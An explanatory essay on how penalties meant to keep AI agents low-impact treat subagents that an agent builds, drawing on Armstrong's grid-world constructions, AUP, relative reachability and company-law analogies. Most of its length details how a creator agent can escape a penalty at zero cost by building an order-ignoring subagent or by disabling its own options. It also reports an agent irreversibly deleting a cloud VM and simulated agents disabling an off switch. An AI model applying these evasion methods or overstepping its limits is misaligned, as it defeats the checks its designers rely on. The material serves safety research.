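# Attributing the effects of AI-created subagents to their creator

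## What a subagent is, and what penalties and liability rules count

A subagent is an AI system that another AI system, its creator, has built, trained, programmed or launched. Attribution is the problem of deciding when, and to what extent, the subagent's effects count as the creator's. AI safety researchers face this problem when they design penalties to discourage an AI system from disrupting its surroundings, because they must choose whose effects each penalty measures. Courts have long faced a similar problem with people who act through companies they own.

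Suppose the manager of a small firm asks an AI system to cut the firm's cloud-computing bill. The system launches four others. One lists the machines the firm rents, another reads the invoices, a third rewrites the scripts that switch machines on and off, and the fourth is told to remove anything that has had no traffic for thirty days. The fourth deletes a virtual machine on which a customer kept the only copy of its accounts. The manager never mentioned deleting anything. The first system never touched the machine, and the instruction it gave the fourth was sensible for most of what the firm rents. The fourth system followed that instruction. It is not obvious who is responsible for the harm.

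The case is invented, but the deletion is plausible. In tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud reported in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, and no later action could undo the deletion. GPT-5 did this directly, whereas in the invented case another system comes between the AI and the deletion.

### Tools, delegates, subagents and successors

An agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions by some rule, usually in pursuit of a goal. A tool makes no choices and only carries out an operation when an agent calls it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to its coding system Claude Code, makes the same distinction. It says that a shell command left running in the background "doesn't spawn an agent", whereas a subagent works on a side task in its own context and sends back a summary. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes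 a personal assistant made of several agents, treats tools as extending what an agent can do and subagents as extending what it can think. The separate context matters for attribution because a creator that receives only a summary may have no record of the step at which things went wrong.

These definitions make the line look firmer than it is. If the first system in the cloud case had written a ten-line script with the same thirty-day rule, the script would have deleted the same machine, and few people would hesitate to call the deletion the first system's own act. It is not obvious why using a language model instead of a script should change that.

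A subagent is a system that a creator brought into operation and that then acts, whether or not it still takes orders. A delegate is any agent to which another agent hands a task, wherever the delegate came from, so a human contractor can be one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes delegation from an ordinary procedure call because a delegate may have goals that differ from the delegator's, so someone has to specify how accountability flows back. Product documentation uses the word "subagent" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for its coding system Codex, uses it only for an agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task. The broader sense matters for attribution because a system that has stopped taking orders is harder to trace to its creator.

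A successor is a subagent that keeps running after its creator has stopped or been replaced. This can happen by design or through neglect. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, deliberately allows it at the highest of three permission levels for launching other agents: none, only children that end when the call that started them returns, and children that can persist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of neglect, in which someone terminates a supervising agent while its subagents keep running, unseen and ungoverned. It recommends that any interruption of the parent should also interrupt its subagents.

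The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in March that coding agents now widely supported subagents, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a mechanism for coordinating "dozens to hundreds of agents". The AI, rather than the user, also increasingly decides when to launch them. In May 2026, OpenAI had Codex launch subagents only on explicit request. By September, it allowed ChatGPT, at its highest setting, to launch them unasked wherever parallel work would help.

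### The penalised objective

Side-effect penalties take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

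A value function gives, for each state, the largest expected discounted total reward that any policy could collect from there. Alex Turner, who devised one of the penalties described below and blogs as TurnTrout, compares reward to the dollars a person has, and attainable value to the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

A reward function that scores only the task assigns nothing to everything else. If a robot earns reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the best policy breaks the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the general remedy. At each step the agent receives

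$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state with which to compare the actual next state, $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much deviation matters.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for a short path that breaks a vase and 9 for a detour that doesn't, and the broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5. The robot prefers the detour once the penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds 2. If it earns 50 for making an omelette, and breaking the eggs also counts as a deviation of 0.5, it still cooks as long as $\beta$ is below 100. Any weight between 2 and 100 therefore prevents the avoidable breakage and permits the breakage that the task requires, which a flat ban on irreversible acts could not do. Finding a suitable weight is harder in a real setting. The natural procedure is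 to start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that this assumes the agent changes smoothly from safe and useless to harmful and effective.

### Two baselines

The baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it is not a standard of good performance. The agent's starting state, the obvious choice, fails as a baseline as soon as anything else in the world changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried with this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

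The inaction baseline compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent now lets the customer eat, because that would have happened anyway. But suppose a vase on the belt will break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact is a lasting deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

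The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for the latest step only. Each action is then penalized once, but delayed effects can be missed. If an agent sets a vase on a conveyor belt, no damage is visible one step later, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline includes the fall too. The solution is to simulate both states forward with the agent idle in each, then compare the two futures. This is essential for subagents because almost nothing in the world has changed when one is launched, and all the harm comes later.

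Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, raised another problem with Turner, taken from later work by Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will blow in and wreck the room unless the agent closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a wrecked room, so closing the door counts as a deviation. Turner had no clean fix. The same reasoning applies if a running subagent takes the place of the wind. Its continued operation is the default, so the agent is penalized for stopping it.

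### Two deviation measures

Relative reachability measures how many options an action has closed off. Write $R(x; y)$ for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version this is the probability that the agent, under its best policy for the purpose, ever gets from $x$ to $y$; a discounted version also counts the time taken. The measure averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

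$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

A room with two positions for the robot and one vase, whole or broken, has four states. All four remain reachable if the robot stays put, but once it walks through the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the deviation is $(0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. Walking around the vase gives a deviation of 0. With two vases there are eight states, and breaking both leaves only two reachable, for a deviation of 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, would give the maximum deviation of 1 once any vase was broken, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

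Attainable utility replaces states with goals. It takes $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and averages the change in what the agent could obtain under each. With $V_i$ as the value function for the $i$-th of them, the deviation is

$$d_{AU} = \frac{|V_1(s_t) - V_1(s'_t)| + \dots + |V_N(s_t) - V_N(s'_t)|}{N}.$$

In the room with one vase, suppose one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, and another is 1 for every step the robot spends on the far side. Suppose also that $\gamma = 0.9$ and each crossing takes one step. Breaking the vase reduces the first value from 10 to 0, and arriving on the far side raises the second from 9 to 10. The deviation is $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$ for the route that breaks the vase and 0.5 for the careful route.

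The remaining 0.5 penalizes a gain, since the robot is now better placed than it was. Relative reachability, as defined above, ignores gains. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) count them because of cases like an off switch. An agent about to be shut down can do more of almost everything if it disables the switch, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, agents under the loss-only versions of both measures disabled the switch, and agents under the versions that counted all change did not. They also note that penalizing gains can hinder changes that people want.

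Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the full method that Turner and colleagues built on this idea. It compares each action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and rescales the result:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted optimally afterwards, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and in small grid-like simulations five of them were enough to keep agents from causing typical side effects, apparently because the ability to reach one goal tends to correlate with the ability to reach others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since applied a penalty of the same form to language-model agents.

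Both measures are indexical: they depend on what one particular agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". On AXRP, Turner gave largely practical reasons for this choice. Designers know which actions a robot has available but cannot easily list a human's, and people can still correct a robot that remains able to do the right thing. Naiff and Goel contrast such measures with penalties on features of the world itself, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, where it makes no difference whether the agent or its subagent caused the change. An indexical penalty does depend on which of them acts, and Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent can exploit this by building a subagent.

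### Limited liability and corporate separateness

Company law deliberately lets a person create something that acts in the world and whose debts are not that person's own. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and its debts belong to it alone. This is called corporate separateness. Limited liability is the further rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. The two usually occur together but don't have to. England allowed businesses to incorporate by simple registration in 1844 but granted limited liability only in 1855, and in the years between, shareholders could have to pay the company's debts from their own property.

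The classic English decision is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to hold Salomon liable for its debts. The House of Lords refused, because the company was a separate legal person from its owner, however completely he controlled it.

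The case for limited liability is mainly economic. If shareholders could lose their houses over a company's debts, people could not safely invest small sums in businesses they do not run. They would have to watch the managers and also one another's wealth, since the richest shareholders would end up paying. Lenders know who they are dealing with and can charge more, demand a personal guarantee or refuse to lend. That argument does not apply to a pedestrian hit by the company's van, who never agreed to bear the risk, and limited liability is hardest to defend in such cases. Shareholders are still liable for wrongs they personally commit, and in narrow circumstances a court will pierce the corporate veil and hold an owner liable for the company's debts.

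*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a study of liability for AI, describes a more graduated arrangement in Roman law, under which a master's liability for a slave's dealings rose with the master's direction of them. A slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund, the *peculium*, that the master had set aside. The master was liable for dealings connected with the fund only up to its value. If the master had ordered the transaction, the master was fully liable.

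An AI subagent fits neither model well. Mukherjee and Chang stress that an AI system is property under current law, so no one can sue it and it owes nothing. Their example is an AI that launches subordinates that infringe copyright. A company at least gives the injured party a defendant with its own assets, however small. If the law treated subagents as legally separate from their creators and changed nothing else, the customer in the cloud case would have a claim against an entity with no assets.

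### Cause, charge and payment

People arguing about subagents often confuse three separate questions: whether the creator caused an effect, whether the effect should count against the creator, and who should pay for it.

In the cloud case, the first system was a cause, since the fourth would never have run without it. The manager's request and the customer's decision to keep a single copy were also causes. Too many parties are causes in this sense for causation alone to settle who is responsible. Causes can also be difficult to trace. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* reports that automatic methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive error remain unreliable with the best current models.

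Charging an effect to the creator means counting it against the creator, either by subtracting from its reward or by finding it at fault. An attribution rule determines when to do this and for how much of the effect. The reasons for charging a creator can differ from the reasons for calling something a cause. For example, a designer may want to charge a creator for everything its subagents do, foreseeable or not, because any exemption gives the creator a reason to act through them.

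Who has to pay is a separate question from who was at fault or in control. An employer pays for a delivery driver's negligence on the job even if it wasn't careless itself, and an insurer pays without anyone thinking it did wrong. Salomon set up and ran his company but owed its creditors nothing. A side-effect penalty may teach the first system to launch its subagents more cautiously, but it transfers no money. The customer's accounts are still gone, and any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

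## How building a subagent defeats a side-effect penalty

An indexical penalty measures what one agent could do, so it can miss what a second agent could do. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works out how much an agent can gain from this omission. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had earlier helped design such penalties, makes the argument using a grid small enough for a reader to count every distance.

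### The grid and its two buttons

The creator is a robot that can move one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can also speak, do nothing, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three pieces to its west fit together into a second robot with the same abilities. A blue button to its east gives the task reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on the button and 0 before and after. A one-way door just west of the button prevents a robot that has gone through to the button from coming back.

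A red button defines the penalty. It carries an auxiliary reward, $R$, which pays 1 the first time any robot steps on red. The creator never collects this reward. Its only use is to measure the creator's power, through the attainable utility $V(s)$: the discounted amount of $R$ the creator would get from state $s$ if it dropped its task and made for red by the best route. With no subagent around,

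$$V(s) = \gamma^{d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the number of moves from the creator to the red button. The creator starts eight moves away, so $V$ starts at $\gamma^8$, or 0.43 if $\gamma = 0.9$. One square closer, it would be 0.48. The creator maximizes the task reward minus $\omega D$, where $D$ is the deviation between $V$ in the current state and $V$ in the baseline state, and $\omega$ is the penalty weight.

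The grid example uses attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues used several, which makes the penalty harder for a subagent to evade.

### Why building costs nothing under the stepwise baseline

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a creator that does nothing for a turn ends up in exactly the baseline state, so its penalty is zero regardless of what else happens in the grid. Once a subagent is running, the creator can therefore stand still forever without penalty. This holds for any deviation measure in a world without randomness. It also holds for AUP as published, because AUP compares each action with doing nothing in the same state. Overman and Bayati replace AUP's attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjust the penalty weight as the agent runs. If the comparison is still with inaction, the penalty for doing nothing remains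 zero under both changes, because the two scores being compared are the same.

The creator's only remaining expense is the cost of building the subagent, and in the grid that cost is zero at every step.

The creator begins by assembling the pieces in the square to its south. Its own distance from the red button stays the same, so $V$ is the same as if it had waited. The subagent would offer a shortcut only if it were assembled on the button itself. If the button were diagonally south-west of the creator, for example, the subagent would be one move from it, but the creator would need at least one turn to finish the subagent. That makes at least two turns in all, and the creator could walk to the button in two.

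While the subagent still has no legs, the creator installs a program that makes it do nothing on its first two turns and then follow any policy the creator chooses. The quickest way to reach red is still for the creator to walk there, so $V$ does not change.

Finally, the creator attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. After this step, $V$ is calculated by assuming that the creator now sets off for red. The subagent will stand still for two turns, and it moves at the same speed as the creator, so it cannot make up the head start to reach the button first or get in the way. $V$ is therefore unchanged again. In reality, the creator does nothing from then on, and two turns later the subagent is free to do anything.

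The two idle turns serve only to give $V$ the right value, which is calculated by supposing that the creator will pursue $R$, though it never does. A program can exploit this whenever $V$ depends on such a supposition. The program makes the subagent help or hinder an $R$-pursuing creator just enough to keep $V$ constant, and releases the subagent once the creator is plainly doing something else.

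Armstrong also gave a general version for the AUP penalty. Suppose the creator can build the subagent in a single action $b$, with a program that tells it to dismantle itself if the creator starts to maximize any auxiliary reward on the next turn, and otherwise to follow some policy $\pi$. AUP calculates $Q_i(s,b)$ on the supposition that the creator does go on to maximize auxiliary reward $i$. Under that supposition the subagent dismantles itself and leaves the world as it would have been if the creator had waited a turn. Hence

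$$Q_i(s,b) = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty for building is zero.

The proof assumes that the subagent can tell which policy the creator is following, that it can remove itself without lasting effects, and that no auxiliary reward depends directly on whether the subagent exists. It also assumes that leaving the subagent to follow $\pi$ never produces more of an auxiliary reward than the creator could have obtained by pursuing that reward alone. Otherwise the creator would maximize the reward by letting the subagent run, and $Q_i(s,b)$ would rise.

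Assuming that an agent builds a subagent in one action is an idealization that separates the penalty for having a subagent from the penalty for building one. The grid example shows that an agent can build one without penalty in one small world. Armstrong expected a superintelligent agent to be able to do so in most worlds, because nobody had shown it to be impossible, but conceded that this was the point most open to criticism. The order of the work matters because a creator that finished a general-purpose robot before programming it would briefly have a machine ready to carry out any instruction, including one to press red, and $V$ could jump. To avoid this, the creator has to fix the program early and make it hard to change.

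### Looking several steps ahead

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy for delayed effects runs the actual and baseline states forward with the agent idle. Armstrong considered the general case, in which the designer runs both states forward under some fixed policy $\pi_0$. These imagined futures are called rollouts. One way to score a state is then to take a weighted average of the attainable utilities along its rollout,

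$$\bar V(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, V(s_{t+j}),$$

where $s_{t+j}$ is the state after $j$ turns of $\pi_0$.

Suppose that $\pi_0$ has the creator walk north. The creator programs the subagent to do as it likes, except that it must preserve the creator's ability to reach red until the creator first departs from $\pi_0$. The creator follows $\pi_0$ in both rollouts, so the attainable utilities match at every stage and building the subagent incurs no penalty. The real creator, however, stands still. On the first turn when $\pi_0$ would have had it walk north, the subagent can tell that it is not in a rollout, and the restriction ends.

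This fails if $\pi_0$ is to do nothing, because the real creator is also doing nothing and the subagent cannot distinguish the two cases. An early version of Armstrong's post tried to solve this by having the creator spin on the spot as a signal. The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that the signal would itself incur a penalty, because the subagent runs all over the grid if the creator spins and then waits, whereas nothing happens if the creator only waits. Armstrong corrected the post and concluded that, in practice, designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts.

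A designer who follows this advice still has some control over the subagent. Once the subagent exists, the creator stays idle and every later penalty is zero, so only the penalty for creating it matters. That penalty compares a future with the subagent to one without it, with the creator idle in both. In effect, the stepwise baseline becomes an inaction baseline that starts at the moment of creation.

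The creator may still prefer building a subagent to acting for itself. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver lets go of the wheel, so a stepwise penalty with idle rollouts applies again at each turn of the wheel. A driver that builds a subagent to steer is compared with inaction only once, at the start. How much of the penalty it avoids depends on what a subagent can do under the inaction baseline.

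### Walking past the red button

If the creator does nothing in the grid, nothing happens, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state and the baseline value of $V$ is always $\gamma^8$. Armstrong first considered a penalty on gains in power alone:

$$D(s) = \max\big(0,\; V(s) - \gamma^8\big).$$

The creator incurs a penalty only on squares from which it can reach red in fewer than eight moves. The short corridor to the blue button runs through such squares, so with a high penalty weight, the creator's best route is a winding corridor that takes 28 turns and yields a discounted task reward of $\gamma^{28}$, about 0.05. The squares at the end of this route are close to red, but they carry no penalty because a robot that has gone through the one-way door can no longer reach red.

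A subagent can take the short corridor and reach blue in nine turns. If building it takes $m$ turns, the creator's reward is $\gamma^{m+9}$, which is more than it would get by walking the winding route itself whenever $m$ is less than 19. With $m = 5$, the reward is 0.23, more than four times what the creator could get by walking.

The subagent passes directly above the red button on its way, and the creator still incurs no penalty. The subagent is then one move from the button, so its own attainable utility is $\gamma$, or 0.9. But $V$ depends on what would happen if the creator started pursuing $R$. The creator is still eight moves away and cannot direct the subagent, so $V$ is still 0.43. Adding the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty might fix this, but the designer would first have to define what counts as a subagent, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could.

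Without the one-way door, the creator has even more reason to build a subagent. The squares around the blue button are now too close to red, so the creator cannot press blue by any route without incurring a penalty. It can still build a subagent, stay where it is and incur none. Even if building the subagent carried some penalty, it could still be the lowest-penalty way to complete the task. The creator's best plan would then be to build another robot, even though the penalty is meant to discourage interference with the world.

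### From "do not gain the power" to "do not do it"

The inaction baseline still restricts the subagent in one way. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot taking that route has to step on it. If the creator programs the subagent to go that way, the creator's own best way of obtaining $R$ is to wait for the subagent to arrive. $V$ then rises from $\gamma^7$ to 1 as the subagent approaches, and the excess over the baseline grows from 0.05 to 0.57. The undiscounted penalty over those eight turns totals about 2.25, compared with a task reward of 1. With any substantial penalty weight, the creator does better by sending the subagent along the long route. The creator still benefits from having built the subagent, because the subagent can go near the red button without a penalty and the creator cannot.

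A small change to the auxiliary reward shows how easily the subagent can get around the remaining restriction. Suppose $R'$ gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now use the short corridor if it pauses on the button for one extra turn, because $R'$ never gives a reward and the creator's attainable utility never rises. The creator still cannot cross, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would maximize $R'$, and a robot maximizing $R'$ would not take the extra turn.

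The creator is therefore subject to the rule "do not gain the power to bring about $R$", and the subagent only to the rule "do not bring about $R$". Twenty billion questions, a measure Armstrong proposed in earlier work on low impact, would impose roughly the second rule. It penalizes changes in a very large number of facts about the world, regardless of who could change them.

Another of Armstrong's grids shows the loss more clearly. Along the top of a long corridor are alcoves containing teleporters, and a robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere. The red button is connected to nothing and can be reached only by teleporting. It is there only so that a penalty on the power to reach it will keep the robot away from the teleporters. The penalty works on the robot itself, which zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest teleporter. But if the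 robot builds a subagent, the subagent can walk into an alcove, gain the power that the designer wanted to prevent, and teleport straight to the blue button without pressing the red one.

Much as before, the creator assembles the subagent without legs and gives it a program that cannot easily be changed. Under this program, the subagent does nothing until the creator is plainly not maximizing $R$, and then may do anything within the remaining restriction. A commenter objected that this is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on whether the creator is maximizing $R$, and what maximizes $R$ depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong replied that the creator wrote the program and so can work out how the subagent will respond. The two could also agree on an unmistakable sign. In the grid, the subagent only needs to get out of the way if the creator starts to move, since a creator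 maximizing $R$ would be walking towards red.

### The price of the escape is command

This works only if the subagent refuses the creator's orders. Suppose the subagent is standing above the red button and would obey if the creator shouted "go south". The creator's best way to obtain $R$ is then to shout, and the subagent presses the button one turn later. $V$ rises to $\gamma$, and the creator incurs a penalty of $\gamma - \gamma^8$, or 0.47. An obedient subagent has to use the winding corridor, like the creator, because its abilities are in effect the creator's own.

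The creator wrote the subagent's program, so the subagent will press the blue button as planned. The creator keeps this design-time control and loses only run-time control, the ability to change the plan afterwards. That may be no loss for a creator with a single fixed goal.

A penalty on gaining power fully counts a subagent that its creator can redirect or recall, but largely overlooks one that follows a fixed program and ignores every instruction. The penalty therefore favours subagents that nobody can call back, even though recallable ones seem safer.

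### Penalties on losing power hold

Armstrong gave a short proof that, under the inaction baseline, building a subagent does not help the creator evade a penalty that applies only to losses, such as standard relative reachability.

Let $v(s; \pi, \rho)$ be the amount of $R$ that results from state $s$ if the creator follows policy $\pi$ and the subagent follows policy $\rho$. The subagent's program is a rule $\sigma$ that fixes its response to each policy the creator might adopt. Writing $s'$ for the baseline state, the creator's excess power is

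$$P_{\text{creator}} = \max_{\pi} v(s; \pi, \sigma(\pi)) - V(s').$$

The excess power of the two robots together, if both were free to pursue $R$, is

$$P_{\text{pair}} = \max_{\pi,\,\rho} v(s; \pi, \rho) - V(s').$$

The maximum for the pair covers every combination open to the creator alone and others besides, so $P_{\text{pair}} \ge P_{\text{creator}}$.

A penalty on losses has the form $\max(0, -P)$, which never increases as $P$ increases. Since the pair's $P is at least the creator's, the pair's penalty can't exceed the creator's. If the designer has kept the creator from becoming too weak, the pair is not too weak either. A penalty on gains has the form $\max(0, P)$, so the creator's penalty no longer limits the pair's, and the pair's excess power can be large while the creator's is zero. With the subagent just above the red button, the pair's excess power is 0.47 and the creator's is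 0.

The proof also explains why a weaker restriction survives. Whatever policy $\pi$ the creator really follows, it cannot beat the best one, so

$$v(s; \pi, \sigma(\pi)) - V(s') \le P_{\text{creator}}.$$

Keeping the creator's excess power low therefore limits how much of $R$ the two robots will actually bring about, but not how much they could. This holds for any grid layout and for each auxiliary reward separately.

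Armstrong illustrated the result for losses with a grid in which the creator starts 15 moves from red and the pieces for the subagent include no legs. To make a subagent that can walk, the creator has to give up its own legs, so it can no longer reach red itself. If the subagent takes no orders and does not go to red within 15 turns, the creator's attainable utility falls below $\gamma^{15}$ and the creator is penalized. Sending the subagent to red in time only postpones the penalty. The button gives its reward only once, so after the subagent presses it, no more $R$ can be obtained and $V$ drops to zero permanently.

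An obedient subagent avoids the penalty. The creator could order it to red at any time, so $V$ stays high even if the creator never gives that order and the subagent walks past red to press blue. The designer loses nothing, because the penalty was meant to preserve the power to reach red, and the creator and subagent together still have it.

To avoid being penalized for gaining power, the creator should therefore build a subagent that ignores its orders, whereas avoiding a penalty for losing power requires keeping one that obeys. Armstrong regretted that the penalty on losses was the one that survived, since designers who want an AI to have little impact usually worry more that it will become too strong.

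Naiff and Goel restate the asymmetry and conclude that the subagent problem does not directly break reachability-based measures. Their conclusion holds only if the measure uses the inaction baseline and ignores gains. Under the stepwise baseline, a creator that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever the measure. The version of relative reachability that counts all change also penalizes gains, and that half of its penalty is as vulnerable to the subagent problem as attainable utility is.

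### A subagent that obeys slowly

AUP penalizes both gains and losses of power, so under the inaction baseline the creator needs a subagent that leaves it with exactly as much power as it had at the start.

In Armstrong's example, the creator again starts eight moves from the red button and gives the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent stays within eight squares of the button and will go there if ordered, but it always takes exactly eight turns to arrive. The creator's attainable utility therefore always equals the baseline, $\gamma^8$. In the meantime, the subagent can do other things, provided it stays in range and keeps off the button. Armstrong compared this to a person who has to keep little cash in hand but must always be able to get more, and who can do both by spending the cash and carrying a bank card.

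With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent must make a similar promise for each one. In the general construction, it disables the creator, with the creator's help, until the creator can only stay silent or ask for more of a particular reward. While the creator is silent, the subagent must not produce more of any reward than the creator could have attained from the baseline state. If the creator asks for more of a reward, the subagent must be able to produce at least that much. It can then adjust its promised response to match the baseline value exactly, so the penalty stays at zero however powerful the subagent becomes.

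Nobody has proved that a subagent can meet these conditions for a large set of rewards in a realistic world. Armstrong acknowledged that the constraints multiply, covering each robot's power, their joint power and their behaviour in situations that never arise, but he thought they were manageable for three reasons. A real agent has far more actions available than a robot in a grid. The subagent is itself intelligent and can balance many requirements at once. The penalty also does not have to reach zero, because almost anything useful the creator might do would incur some penalty, so building a subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives. These arguments draw on small examples and fall well short of a proof. A designer who knew the subagent's likely methods could also choose auxiliary rewards that those methods would disturb.

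### Which penalties survive

The table gives Armstrong's results for three types of penalty. "Yes" means that a subagent neutralizes the penalty.

| Type of penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical (facts about the world) | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on losing power | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gaining power | Yes | Mostly |

The entries are not equally well supported. In the stepwise column, an idle creator certainly incurs no penalty, but it also has to build the subagent without incurring much penalty, and idle rollouts would restore some of the restriction. The "No" for penalties on losing power depends on the inequality between the creator and the pair. The "No" for non-indexical penalties is true almost by definition. For "Mostly", it is proved that the pair cannot bring about too much of the auxiliary rewards, but it is only expected that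 the creator can escape the rest.

Armstrong considered the three named measures under the inaction baseline. He judged that an agent could build a subagent under twenty billion questions or relative reachability, but would not escape the penalty. Under attainable utility, he judged that it could "probably" build one and would mostly escape the penalty. AUP as published is more vulnerable than this suggests, because it makes a new comparison with inaction at each step.

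In the extreme case, which Armstrong called the ultimate subagent, the creator sits silently in a box inside a larger machine. The machine has promised to obey the creator in certain circumstances that will never occur. Formally, the creator has the same attainable utilities as before, so the penalty measures no change. The machine pursues the same task under a weaker penalty that does not stop it from accumulating power. In every practical sense, the machine is the original agent with fewer restrictions, but the formal definition still identifies the silent robot in the box as the agent.

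### Evasion without a subagent

The robot in the box has escaped the penalty by becoming less able to act. Armstrong took the general problem to be that a penalty based on what an agent could do in future gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future actions. In the original grid, if the penalty applied only to gains in attainable utility, the creator could avoid it without building a second robot. It could disable its own ability to turn while walking, then go straight down the short corridor to the blue button. It would pass close to red without ever being able to reach it, so its attainable utility would not rise.

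The same thing can happen under the stepwise baseline. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot starts seven moves from red and eight from blue. The short route to blue passes within three moves of red, while a 46-move detour to blue takes the robot as far as 30 moves from red. Red lies to the south of the short route, and the robot can disable its own southward movement for a fixed period without losing time. Suppose blue is worth 2 and red 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty weight of 1 and undiscounted penalties. The short route then yields a net 0.36, and the detour yields −0.86. If the robot first blocks itself from going south for 31 turns, it incurs a single penalty for the lost power and then walks past red without further penalty, for a net 0.41. The incentive depends on the numbers. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the robot does better to take the short route with its movement intact.

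The robot gives up the option of going south to the red button, which it would never have used, because just having that option made it look powerful. Odysseus, by contrast, had himself tied to the mast because he expected to steer towards the Sirens if he stayed free.

Preventing the agent from altering its own list of actions would not be enough, because it can get the same result by changing its surroundings. For example, it could wedge itself into a track that runs only east and west. "Go south" would still be on the list, but choosing it would have no effect.

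## Changing what the penalty counts

Designers can make the penalty ignore power and count only what happens to the world. A robot then gains nothing by wedging itself into a track to look less powerful. Building a second robot doesn't help it either, because a change counts the same whichever robot makes it. Designers can also keep measuring power but include the subagent's, or penalize the creator for building a subagent.

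### Counting changes in the world

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) defined the main penalty of this type, called twenty billion questions. The designer lists a very large number of varied facts about the world, such as the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every listed fact count as the same world, which keeps the positions of individual atoms out of the comparison. The AI estimates how likely each combination of facts would be if it were running and if it had never run, so nobody has to measure them.

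The signal that starts the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so a world in which the AI never ran is a real possibility. Write $X$ for the event that the signal arrives, $\neg X$ for the event that it fails, and $F_w$ for the listed facts as they stand in world $w$. The penalty is

$$D_{\text{world}} = \max_w \big| P(F_w \mid X) - P(F_w \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

The formula uses probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. If the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, and that voter's mood swings a close election, the AI could not have predicted the result. Its estimates with and without $X$ hardly differ, so it receives almost no penalty.

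Suppose the list in the cloud case contains only one fact, whether the customer's accounts still exist at the end of the month. If the probability that they do is 0.99 when the first system never runs and 0.60 when it launches the fourth with the thirty-day rule, the penalty is 0.39, whichever system issues the delete command.

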